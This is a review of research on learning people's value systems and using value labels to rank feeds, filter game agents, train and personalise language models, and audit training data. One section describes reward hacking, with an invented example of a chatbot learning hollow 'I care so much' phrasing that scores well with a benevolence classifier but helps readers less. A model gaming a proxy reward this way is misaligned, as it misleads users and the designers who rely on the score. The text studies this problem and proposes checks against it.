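The improvement from 80.7% to 84.5% is weak evidence that the travellers had three different value systems. Extra groups tend to raise the figure anyway, because the program puts each person in whichever group best fits their nine choices. Even if the choices were predicted by coin tosses, one sequence of nine tosses would on average match half of a traveller's choices, and the best of three sequences would match 64%.

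The purpose of the journeys, which the program was not given, provides better evidence. People on business trips made up 23% of the group that valued time, compared with 9% of all travellers. Shoppers were twice as common in the group that valued cost as among all travellers, but that group had only 38 people, so the difference is between about six shoppers and an expected three. These patterns may reflect the kind of trip more than the person. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) keeps the grounding fixed but lets each person's weights change between, say, a business trip and a holiday.

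The weight of 0.99 on comfort looks odd, and it probably reflects the method more than the preferences of Swiss travellers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway; they did not ask anyone which routes were more comfortable. In the 28% of comparisons where neither route was better on both counts, they placed no constraint on the program's comfort scores. The part of the program that scores comfort also received time and cost as inputs, so in these cases it could raise the comfort score of whichever route people had chosen. The researchers suggest that the program exploited this lack of constraint. Its comfort score may therefore include some of the appeal of a fast or cheap train.

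For comparison, they trained a similar network on the choices alone, without any values. It reproduced 96.4% of them, but its scores matched the comparisons for time, cost and comfort in only about half of cases or fewer. They conclude that a weighted sum of simple values can't fully explain people's choices, and that their method gives up some accuracy in return for explanations a person can follow. The network is flexible, so it may also have reached 96.4% partly by memorising individual choices. Either way, a model can predict people's choices well without correctly representing the values behind them.

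### Coherence and its ceiling

To measure how well one shared grounding fits many people, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define its coherence. For a single value,

coherence = 1 − the average, over people, of the share of their comparisons on that value that the shared ranking gets wrong.

A grounding's overall coherence is the average coherence of its values. A coherence of 1 means the shared ranking matches everything that everyone said.

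Disagreement about what a value means limits the coherence that any learning program can achieve. Suppose Ann, Bob and a third traveller, Carl, compare the same four pairs of routes for comfort. For Ann and Bob, comfort mainly means not changing trains. Carl doesn't mind changing but hates waiting on platforms.

| Comparison | Ann | Bob | Carl | Best shared ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has fewer changes and a shorter headway than B | A | A | A | A |
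| C has fewer changes and a shorter headway than D | C | C | C | C |
| E has fewer changes, F a shorter headway | E | E | F | E |
| G has fewer changes, H a shorter headway | G | G | H | G |
| Match with the shared ranking | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | |

The coherence is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83, and no other ranking could do better, because any answer to the third or fourth comparison contradicts somebody. The average also obscures how poorly the ranking fits Carl's choices. If nine people in ten agreed with Ann and Carl was the tenth, coherence would be 0.95, but the ranking would still be wrong about half of Carl's comparisons. In practice, the scale also starts above zero. When three people choose between two routes, at least two of them agree, so a ranking that always follows the majority has a coherence of at least 0.67.

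In the Swiss study, coherence was 1.0 in every run, which shows that the program can learn a grounding it receives as comparisons. This isn't evidence that the travellers shared a grounding, because the researchers had used the same rules to produce the comparisons for all of them. The rule for comfort also didn't settle exactly those cases on which Ann and Carl disagree. Even the travellers' own choices couldn't have revealed a disagreement directly, since no two travellers had compared the same pair of routes.

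*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to sequences of actions. A sequence's score for a value is the sum of its steps' scores. The method was tested on two simulated societies, one of 15 firefighters who weigh professionalism against saving lives at all costs, and one of 28 drivers who weigh reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The agents weighted these values in various ways, but all agents in a society received the same "ground truth" grounding.

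The coherence of the learned grounding, measured on comparisons held back from training, was 0.97 and 0.95 for the two firefighting values. For the drivers, it was 0.89 for reaching the destination, 0.88 for safety and only 0.75 for comfort. These agents agreed perfectly about what each value meant, so the whole shortfall comes from imperfect learning. With real people, a coherence of 0.75 could mean that they disagree about comfort, that the program has learned it badly, or both. To tell which, researchers would have to compare people's answers with one another before training.

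### Is there a shared grounding to learn?

Both studies assume a shared grounding, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give several reasons. One, from sociology, is that people who grow up in the same society learn its values and their meanings from one another. Another is that some fields seem to have reached a near-consensus. Their example is medicine, where professionals broadly agree on what respecting a patient's autonomy involves. They contrast this agreement on meaning with the importance people give to values, on which international surveys find large differences.

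The researchers' practical reason for assuming a shared grounding is that it lets them compare the weights people give to values. If Ann and Carl mean different things by comfort, it makes little sense to say that both give it a weight of 0.2, or to group them on that basis. The need for comparison is a good reason to want a shared grounding, but it isn't evidence that one exists. The researchers accept that the assumption may fail, particularly in multicultural societies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the work.

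An agent that wrongly assumes someone shares its scores for each option can misjudge that person's priorities. Suppose Carl gives comfort a weight of 0.6, and time and cost 0.2 each. By the shared scores in the first table, he should prefer the express to the regional service, by 0.58 to 0.56. But Carl hates waiting, and would give the express 0.5 for comfort and the regional service 0.6, so by his own scores the regional service wins by 0.62 to 0.52. An agent that sees him choose it and relies on the shared scores will infer that he cares more about money than he does, and may next offer him a cheap train with a two-hour wait.

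Even trained annotators with the same definitions often disagree about which values a text expresses. But comparing two trains may be easier than labelling a sentence, because the person doesn't have to guess what a writer meant or decide how much comfort is enough for a "yes". They can also see both trains' prices and timetables.

Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) provide some support for this reply in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. They first asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the UK to describe situations in which particular values mattered. People rarely described the same ones. Across 23 values, only seven situations in Brazil, seven in the UK and none in India came up in at least half of the answers for a value.

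The researchers then showed examples to other students in Brazil and the UK and asked which of six values each one promoted. For 86 of 137 examples, both groups clearly favoured the value the researchers had in mind. The Brazilians were also more likely than not to recognise examples that came mainly from the British. So people may think of different examples of a value but still recognise one another's.

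A few examples divided the two countries sharply. Most Brazilians connected travelling with pleasure, while most Britons connected it with freedom. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of the Britons chose freedom. In such cases, an agent that used one grounding for both countries would misread people in one of them. The study is only indirect evidence about groundings, because the students matched examples to values rather than ranking options by how well they served a value. Two people can agree that both trains relate to comfort but disagree about which is more comfortable.

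The assumption is probably safer for some values than for others. Anyone can read time efficiency off a timetable, but people are more likely to disagree about comfort, and still more about fairness. A direct and fairly inexpensive test would ask several people to compare the same pairs of options for one value, including pairs where the obvious criteria conflict, and to repeat some of the comparisons a few weeks later. If people contradict one another much more often than they contradict themselves, and the dissenters follow a consistent rule as Carl does, the value has more than one grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave groundings that differ between people to future work.

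### From a label to a ranking

A value classifier doesn't produce a grounding, shared or not. If it labels the descriptions of two trains "comfort", the agent knows that comfort is relevant but not which train to choose. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make this point about earlier text-based methods, including Axies, which they say "cannot reason about value preferences". Their own work starts with a list of values, perhaps taken from texts, and derives the rankings from comparisons.

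Polarity brings a value label a little closer to something an agent can act on. If an agent counts support for a value as +1, no mention as 0 and opposition as −1, it can rank options, but with only three levels, at least two of any four options must tie. *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) uses a finer scale. One language model labels the values in a text, and another grades each from strong support through neutral to strong resistance. Another possible grade, that the text gives the value a new meaning, has no obvious place in a ranking.

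De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues present their intensity grades as a step towards decisions that take values into account, but they tested only the labels. On 7,600 sentences from ValueEval'24, the labels had a macro F1 of 0.30, which is respectable for this dataset. The dataset has no intensity grades for comparison, so the accuracy of their grades is unknown.

A more basic problem is that the grades describe the text, not the train. The instructions tell the model to look for emotional tone, repetition and emphasis. An operator's leaflet that enthusiastically praises comfort would therefore receive "strong support", while a timetable that lists a direct train with reserved seats would receive no value label. An agent that ranked trains by these grades would send its user to the operator with the most emphatic advertising.

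A language model could instead compare the options directly. A developer would describe two journeys to it, ask which is more comfortable, and use the answers to train a Bradley-Terry model, just as with human comparisons. Each pair should appear in both orders, because position can affect a model's answers, as Zhu and colleagues found with long lists of values. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of options. Twenty options make 190 pairs per value, which is manageable for a model but would be exhausting for a person.

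Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't try this in any of their studies, so we don't yet know how well such a grounding would match people's own comparisons. Coherence would be a natural measure of this. The model would also produce one ranking for everybody unless the developer specified whose comfort to consider. Its ranking might match Ann's only because more people write about missed connections than about long waits.

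### Estimating priorities from choices and reasons

Labels are more directly useful when the text is a person's explanation of a choice. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert et al., 2024) used a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, where 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies. They could explain why they had given points to a policy, and 876 did so at least once. Because people were explaining their support, a value they mentioned was usually one they thought the policy served, so a label that records only whether a value is present is more informative here than it would be on an arbitrary text.

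Four annotators had labelled the explanations with values, and Liscio and colleagues worked with the five most frequent values. They began with a table of values and policies as a crude grounding. A cell contains 1 if at least 20 explanations of that policy were labelled with the value, and 0 otherwise. A person's score for a value is the total points they gave to policies with a 1 for that value.

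| Policy | Points in the example | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Residents do it themselves | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The market decides | 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy storage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
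| Become a major supplier | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score from choices alone | | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |

The points in this example come from the paper. Suppose this person wrote only one explanation, for the market policy, and mentioned only leadership. The choices alone rank cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape above leadership. The method treats this mismatch as a sign that the table is wrong for this person and sets the market policy's cells for those three values to 0. Cost-effectiveness then falls to 70 and cooperation to 50, and leadership rises from fourth place to third.

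Liscio and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding. If a value influenced the choice, it should therefore appear in the explanation. This is plausible for a carefully considered choice, but people leave out what seems obvious and may give a reason that sounds better than the real one.

To test the method, two evaluators who knew the consultation read people's choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. When the evaluators agreed, the full method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. The gap is partly due to how weak the choices-only method is. Cost-effectiveness is marked 1 for every policy, so it gets the maximum score from anyone who distributes 100 points, and the choices-only method ranks it first, or joint first,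 for all 1,376 people. Using explanations alone worked almost as well as the full method, so most of the useful information came from the labels on people's reasons.

The evaluators' judgements are also a weak standard. They answered "I do not know" in more than a quarter of cases, and they agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons that both judged. Pairwise comparisons therefore do not guarantee agreement when people have to infer someone else's priorities. The participants, who could have said which judgements were right, did not take part in the evaluation.

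The main results relied on human labels. When Liscio and colleagues instead used labels from a classifier with a micro F1 of 0.64, the estimated rankings changed on average by the equivalent of reversing slightly less than one pair of values in ten. For some people, the change was much larger. The researchers suggest that an agent could ask people whether it had understood their explanations, starting with those whose choices and explanations conflict most. In a simulation, this order improved the estimates no faster than asking people at random.

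The method treats a conflict between a person's choices and reasons as a sign that the table is wrong for that person. It therefore allows people to differ about which values a policy involves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead keep the grounding fixed and attribute such differences to the weights. Carl's case shows that choices alone can't show which approach is right, and that an explanation such as "I hate waiting" is needed.

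### Can text fix what a value means?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally to representing values as bare text. Suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot might help by giving the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the concepts. The instruction doesn't determine which it should do, because it doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty. The chatbot has to interpret "helpful" again in each case, and nobody can be sure it will do so consistently. The paper argues that asking the student what "helpful" means only postpones the problem, because the chatbot has no criteria for judging whether the answer is adequate.

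The same objection applies to a label such as "comfort", and a grounding partly answers it. Once the trains have comfort scores, the agent's interpretation is fixed for those trains, and anyone can inspect it. But Edelman and colleagues also object to bare rankings, which record what someone prefers but not why. A grounding improves on this by giving each value its own ranking, but those rankings still lack reasons. Suppose a new night train has beds but no tables. Comparisons of ordinary trains won't show whether Ann would find it comfortable. If the agent also had Ann's reason for wanting comfort, which is to work on the way, it could predict that she would miss the table.

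Edelman and colleagues therefore call for "thick models of value", which give values a structure that includes reasons and links to other values. They admit that such models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations, though one existing approach records what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. They also argue against text mostly with examples like the exam, and don't measure how inconsistently current language models interpret such instructions. They exempt the law from this criticism because it has precedents and rules of interpretation, and a detailed annotation codebook has a little of the same structure.

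Reasons would also help when people mean different things by the same value. If Ann's record says that comfort means not having to change trains with luggage, and Carl's says that it means not waiting on a cold platform, the designers can replace comfort with two values, few changes and short waits. Ann and Carl would agree on how every train ranks on each of these, so their disagreement about what comfort means would become a difference in how they weight the two values. This makes the list of values longer, and it works only if people can say what they mean by a value and the agent has data on each new value. Fairness would be harder to divide in this way, because people may also disagree about what counts as an equal share of the work.

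## How are value labels used to steer rankings and language models?

Value labels are easier to use in a social media feed than in a train booking, because a feed only has to choose among texts. A label that describes what a text expresses may therefore be enough, even without a grounding. Labels can also steer a system that acts or writes for itself, such as a game-playing agent or a chatbot, but the system may then learn to act or write in ways that receive the label without serving the value.

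### Re-ordering a feed

Platforms such as X mostly order posts by how likely a user is to click, like or share them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that re-orders a user's feed by Schwartz's 19 values instead. GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, along with definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers labelled. It then scores the post from 0 to 6 for each value. A post scores 0 if it contradicts the value or doesn't express it, so a post attacking tradition and a post unrelated to tradition both score 0 for that value.

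The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). If x<sub>v</sub> is the post's score for value *v* and w<sub>v</sub> is the user's weight, the post's total is

score = Σ<sub>v</sub> w<sub>v</sub> · x<sub>v</sub>

The system sorts the posts by this total and keeps the platform's order for ties.

Suppose Ann wants to see posts with more humility, somewhat more care for others and slightly less focus on success. She sets humility to 1, caring to 0.5 and achievement to −0.25. The posts and scores in this example are invented.

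| Post | Caring | Humility | Achievement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse describes how much a patient taught her | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| A man thanks the neighbours who mended his roof | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A founder is "humbled" to win a third award | 0 | 0 | 5 | −1.25 |

If GPT-4o treats "humbled" as a sign of humility and gives the founder's post a 6 for that value, the post's total rises to 4.75 and it moves from last place to first. An error of *e* points on a value changes the total by w<sub>v</sub> × *e*, so an error of the same size changes the total most on the values the user weights most heavily.

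To see how common such mistakes are, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with the human ratings of 4,562 posts that Epstein and colleagues had collected. GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points from the average rating, while an individual rater's were 1.07 points from the average of the others. GPT-4o did worse than an individual rater only on achievement, stimulation and hedonism, and by at most 0.21 points, but the last two were the values that appeared most strongly in X's own ranking. The raters had counted a value as expressed even if the post opposed it, so the comparison doesn't test whether GPT-4o correctly gives such posts a 0 for that value.

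#### Can people recognise their own values in a feed?

In the first of two experiments, 141 Americans filled in a values questionnaire and then saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they had rated highly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised feeds ranked by rule conformity 94% of the time but those ranked by interpersonal conformity only 47% of the time, though fewer than 20 people saw each kind.

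In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed in 73% of trials, and those who moved several did so in 62%. The researchers think keeping several values in mind is harder. Some people probably also saw different values in the posts than GPT-4o did. Each person used the system in a single session, and the experiments measured recognition rather than preference, so we don't know whether people would choose such a feed in daily life.

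The researchers then examined 188 re-ranked feeds from the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. They compared each with X's order using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of posts in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The mean tau was 0.06. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts, hardly more than chance. Shuffling the posts at random would also give a tau near zero, so this result does not support Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The system also re-ordered only posts that X had already picked for the user. The low tau shows that ranking by values changes a feed a great deal, but not that it improves the feed.

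There is better evidence that the new order was related to people's values. The weights people chose had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers. Posts expressing self-transcendence also gained much more prominence than posts expressing self-enhancement. But both the ranking and this last measurement used GPT-4o's labels, so if GPT-4o mislabeled a boast that began with "humbled" as humility, moving it to the top of the feed would count as a gain in humility.

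#### A longer menu of values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) present a browser extension that re-orders users' X feeds as they browse, based on values the users choose from a list of 78. To make the list, the researchers started with 145 values from six frameworks, removed those that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, and then merged values whose labels often occurred in the same posts. In a test of 12 values, the classifier that labels posts agreed 81% of the time with the average of five annotators on whether a value was present.

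In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full library could say more precisely what they wanted than those with only one framework's values. The library includes values that Schwartz's list lacks, such as humour, but it does not record which values conflict. Merging values because they occur together also risks combining two that merely belong to the same topics.

### A moral filter for game-playing agents

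Re-ordering a feed leaves the posts unchanged. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to change what a system does. It used a moral text classifier to restrain agents playing 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. Players type commands such as "take lamp", and the score often ignores or even rewards theft and violence. The classifier judged whether an action was wrong in general, without naming a value.

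It read each possible action as a short sentence beginning with "I". If its score f(a) for the wrongness of action *a* passed a threshold *t*, the program subtracted 10 from Q(a), the agent's estimate of the points the action would eventually bring:

Q′(a) = Q(a) − 10 · [f(a) > t]

The penalty was large enough to rule the action out in practice. In another version, the classifier was part of the reward, and the agent lost half a point after each action labeled immoral.

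Hendrycks and colleagues spent six months marking the morally significant events in the games' source code, which let them measure how the agents actually behaved. The classifier did not learn from these marks. In the table, the immorality score is the total severity of everything an agent did to harm others in an episode, and "correct labels" means that the agent received the researchers' marks instead of the classifier's judgments.

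| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Classifier in the reward | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| Classifier as a filter | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Correct labels in the reward | 1.26 | 3.6% |
| Correct labels as a filter | 0.13 | 3.5% |

The filter reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress, but correct labels would have removed nearly all immorality, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes. In three of the games, the filtered agent behaved worse than the unguided one. The reward was less effective than the filter even with correct labels, presumably because an agent can accept a small penalty if the action earns enough points. One advantage of a reward is that it can account for what happened after the action.

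These agents completed under 4% of their games. An agent better at finding profitable actions would also be better at finding the harmful ones the classifier misses.

### Training a language model toward a value profile

In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar use of labels for chatbots, with a separate score for each of Schwartz's ten original values. They took 2,500 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, with two replies to each. GPT-4 labelled every reply five times with different prompts, and a majority vote decided the label: +1 if the reply supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. Three people with master's degrees in psychology corrected the labels where GPT-4 had been inconsistent.

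One question was how much a hitman costs. A reply warning that hiring one is illegal received +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. A reply that listed prices received +1 for achievement, because it completed the task, and −1 for conformity and security.

Yao and colleagues then trained an evaluator to predict these labels and suggested using it as a source of reward. The designers choose a target profile, perhaps from a national survey or one user's questionnaire, and the model earns more the closer its replies come to that profile. With ordinary straight-line distance, the reward would be

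reward = −√(Σ<sub>v</sub> (x<sub>v</sub> − t<sub>v</sub>)²),

where x<sub>v</sub> is the evaluator's label for the reply and t<sub>v</sub> is the target. If the target is 1 for conformity, security and benevolence and 0 for everything else, the warning earns 0, the maximum. The price list earns −√(1 + 4 + 4 + 1), or about −3.2. The 2023 paper only outlined this training, and the version published in 2024 carried it out.

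The best evaluator in the 2023 paper, based on Llama 2, was right 83% of the time overall, but only 72% of the time for security and 63% for benevolence. Its accuracy of over 93% on stimulation and hedonism is less impressive because those values seldom came up. Security and benevolence were two of the four values that most clearly separated safe replies from unsafe ones, so a model trained on this reward would have received its least reliable feedback on values that were especially important for safety.

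#### Changing survey answers to change judgments

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, fine-tuned language models without using a text classifier. They wrote 594 statements that someone who holds a given value might endorse, and asked three small open models to rate each from 1 to 6. To reduce the weight a model gives to security, for example, they fine-tuned it to rate every security statement 1 while keeping its other ratings the same. On new statements, the ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, and the other ratings moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

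To test whether the models' judgments had changed too, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdicts that a strong and a weak commitment to it would favour. In one example, someone who has only just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend money. A strong commitment to security favours the verdict "not in the wrong", and a weak one favours "in the wrong". Two people checked 290 of the labels and found them mostly reasonable, rating the choice of value 4.1 out of 5 and the verdicts 4.4.

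If training against security works, the model should give more probability to the verdict that goes with a weak commitment. The researchers measured this with

gain = Δp(weak) − Δp(strong) + 0.5 · Δp(neutral),

where Δp is the change in a verdict's probability compared with a model that had the same training with unchanged ratings. If "in the wrong" rises from 30% to 40% and "not in the wrong" falls from 60% to 50%, the gain is 0.10 + 0.10, or 20%. A reported gain is therefore about twice the probability that has moved from one verdict to its opposite.

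| Model | Fall in survey ratings | Average gain on disputes | Gain for conformity | Gain for conformity with reworded statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 5.1% | −3.6% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 10.6% | −2.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.57 | 18.5% | −3.0% | 2.0% |

Qwen3 was the most responsive model, but its probabilities shifted only modestly, by about nine percentage points on average. Two other methods that learned from the same statements, paired with generated opposites, had little effect or the wrong effect. For conformity, all three models learned to give low ratings, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction.

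Nie and colleagues noticed that most conformity statements were about restraint, such as following rules or maintaining order. When they reworded the statements to describe actions, the gain became positive for all three models. Rewording statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism to describe restraint reduced the gains for those values. The wording of the examples, as well as the value they were meant to express, therefore affected what a model learned.

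The models also played text games in which they could earn points and gain power. Reducing achievement lowered all three models' game scores, as expected. Reducing power had mixed effects, perhaps because the survey statements about power described legitimate influence and recognition, while the games recorded harmful power-seeking.

#### Choosing which values should guide a reply

A newer approach uses labels to decide which of a person's values matter for a particular question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start with the user's questionnaire scores, adjusted so that u<sub>v</sub> is positive for values the user ranks above their own average and negative for the rest. A language model labels the question with a relevance r<sub>v</sub> of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each value. The system multiplies the two,

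s<sub>v</sub> = u<sub>v</sub> · r<sub>v</sub>,

and tells the chatbot to favour the two values with the highest results. It also names up to two relevant values that matter less to the user.

Suppose Bob asks a chatbot whether to take a better job far from his sick father. His value scores might be 1.2 for caring, 0.9 for stimulation and −0.8 for achievement. If caring and achievement have a relevance of 1 and stimulation 0.5, the weighted scores are 1.2, 0.45 and −0.8, so the chatbot will favour caring and stimulation over achievement. If the classifier does not label caring as relevant, the chatbot will consider Bob's love of novelty but not his concern for his father, and may well advise him to take the job.

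The researchers tested the method on invented dilemmas with 152 real questionnaire profiles. They also fine-tuned the chatbot on pairs of replies, one labelled as expressing a value and one not. GPT-4o-mini rated which values each reply expressed, and the table gives the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities. GPT-4o rated how logically each reply supported its recommendation.

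| What Llama 3.1 8B received | Match with the user's priorities | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 priorities | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details did not help here, which is a good reason not to substitute them for someone's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the advantage of the selected values over the full list partly to selection. But when they left out the values to play down, the match fell to about 0.30, nearly the same as with the full list. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from telling the chatbot which values to play down. This fits Schwartz's idea that a value guides a choice through its rank relative to other values.

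Users who put power, wealth or achievement first got a poorer match with every method. The researchers suspect that chatbots' usual training makes them cautious and considerate, so replies that favour such values are harder to produce.

### When the label becomes the target

All these methods depend on the label remaining a good sign of the value while a system is trained to obtain that label. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of how language models learn from rewards, describes the general problem as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high reward without learning the behaviour its designers wanted. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines it as the proxy reward, which drives the training, going up while the true reward, which the designers care about, goes down. For value labels, the proxy is the classifier's score and the true reward is how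 well the reply serves the value.

Designers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the standard form:

r′ = r − (1/β) · D<sub>KL</sub>(p ‖ p<sub>0</sub>)

Here *r* is the classifier's score, p<sub>0</sub> and *p* are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each reply, and D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much they differ. A larger β weakens the penalty. The model that maximises the average of r′ gives each reply a probability proportional to p<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>βr</sup>.

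In an invented example, people ask a chatbot how to tell a relative that they can't lend money. In 90% of its replies, the original model suggests tactful wording and other ways to help. A benevolence classifier scores these replies 0.6, and readers score them 0.8. The other 10% begin with "I care so much about you both" and offer little else. The classifier scores these 0.95, but readers score them 0.3.

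| | Original model | Strong penalty (β = 1) | Weak penalty (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that only sound caring | 10% | 14% | 79% |
| Average classifier score | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Average reader score | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The model barely changes under a strong penalty and learns the phrase under a weak one. The penalty limits how much the model changes but can't make those changes improve its replies, because the classifier still scores the worse replies higher.

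Feeds can have the same problem without any training, because writers can adapt their posts to the ranking. If a platform promoted humility for everyone, writers who wanted a larger audience would have an incentive to say they were humbled. Letting users set their own weights reduces this incentive, since no single phrase would then help a post in every feed.

#### What the experiments show so far

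Neither Nie and colleagues nor Poole and Jahanbakhsh rewarded a model directly with a value classifier's score, so their results can't show how badly such training might go wrong. The results do show that a model can do much better on one measure of a value than on another. For example, the low conformity ratings did not carry over to verdicts.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate the values expressed in replies from the original chatbot and from the version that received only the selected values. On a scale from 1 to 6, ratings of the selected values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 (a difference of 0.19 before rounding), while ratings of other values hardly changed. The increase was in the intended direction, but a reader might not notice it, even though the automatically measured match with users' priorities had nearly tripled. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the original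 replies already scored fairly high, which left less room to improve.

This is not evidence of reward hacking, because the chatbot in that comparison had only received a different prompt. Hacking would be more likely in the fine-tuned version, which learned from replies that language models had written and labelled. That version had the best automatic score, but the study of human value ratings did not include it.

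#### Held-out judges and human checks

Detecting this problem requires a new judge as well as new questions, because a phrase that causes the classifier to err on one question will probably do so on the next. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal numbers as it writes. They set its strength using the same automatic raters that later graded it, although on different dilemmas, so the method may be partly tuned to the raters rather than to users.

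A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Language models share some confusions between values, so replacing GPT-4o-mini with another model may leave the same phrase undetected. Hendrycks and colleagues had a much better check because the annotations in the games' source code recorded what the agent had done, not how its command was worded. Chatbot designers have no such record, so they need human readers, ideally ones who judge both whether the advice would help and which values it expresses.

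*Sailing by the Stars* lists other remedies: rewards that are harder to manipulate, monitoring for unusual behaviour, keeping feedback separate from what the model can influence, and auditing the data behind the reward. It also warns against having one model both write and judge a reply, since the model may learn to exploit its own standards. For value labels, it would also help to make two edited versions of a reply and score each one. The first would remove the caring phrases and keep the advice, and the second would keep the phrases and make the advice useless. If the benevolence score falls only for the first version, the classifier is responding to the phrases.

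Designers can also reduce the risk by choosing what to label. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh select values for a prompt, the classifier labels the user's question, not the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot can't get a better label by rewording its reply. A mistaken label can still lead to bad advice, as in Bob's case, but the chatbot isn't rewarded for exploiting such mistakes.

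## How are value labels used to audit training data and deployed models?

Developers can also use value labels to audit a training dataset or a large sample of a chatbot's replies. They label the texts and count how often each value occurs. No model is being trained to get particular labels, so reward hacking isn't a concern. But the labels may describe something other than the values the auditor cares about, and classification errors can distort the counts.

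### Value Imprint: counting values in training data

Chatbots learn partly from preference datasets, in which a person or another model has marked the better of two replies. Training on these choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three datasets that developers use to train chatbots. The largest was a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. The others were OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons (questions with researched answers) and Alpaca GPT-4 (instructions with answers by GPT-4).

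To build a list of values, the researchers searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value", noted which value each paper was mainly about, and grouped similar ones until they had seven. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 of Anthropic's conversations with one value each. Before starting, all five labelled the same 200 conversations and reached an alpha of 0.85, higher than the agreement in most studies of value labels. They had discussed the categories at length beforehand and had only seven to choose from.

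Next, they trained a RoBERTa classifier on 80% of these labels and tested it on the rest. Its F1 ranged from 0.63 for empathy and helpfulness to 0.88 for justice and rights. They then ran it on all three datasets, about 410,000 texts in total, and checked 500 of its answers by hand, of which 84% were right.

| Value | Hand-labelled sample | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
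|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The other four values each made up between 6% and 10% of the hand-labelled sample: duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, and well-being and peace. Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour useful information over prosocial and civic values, and they worry that models trained on them will perform poorly in situations that call for empathy or a sense of justice.

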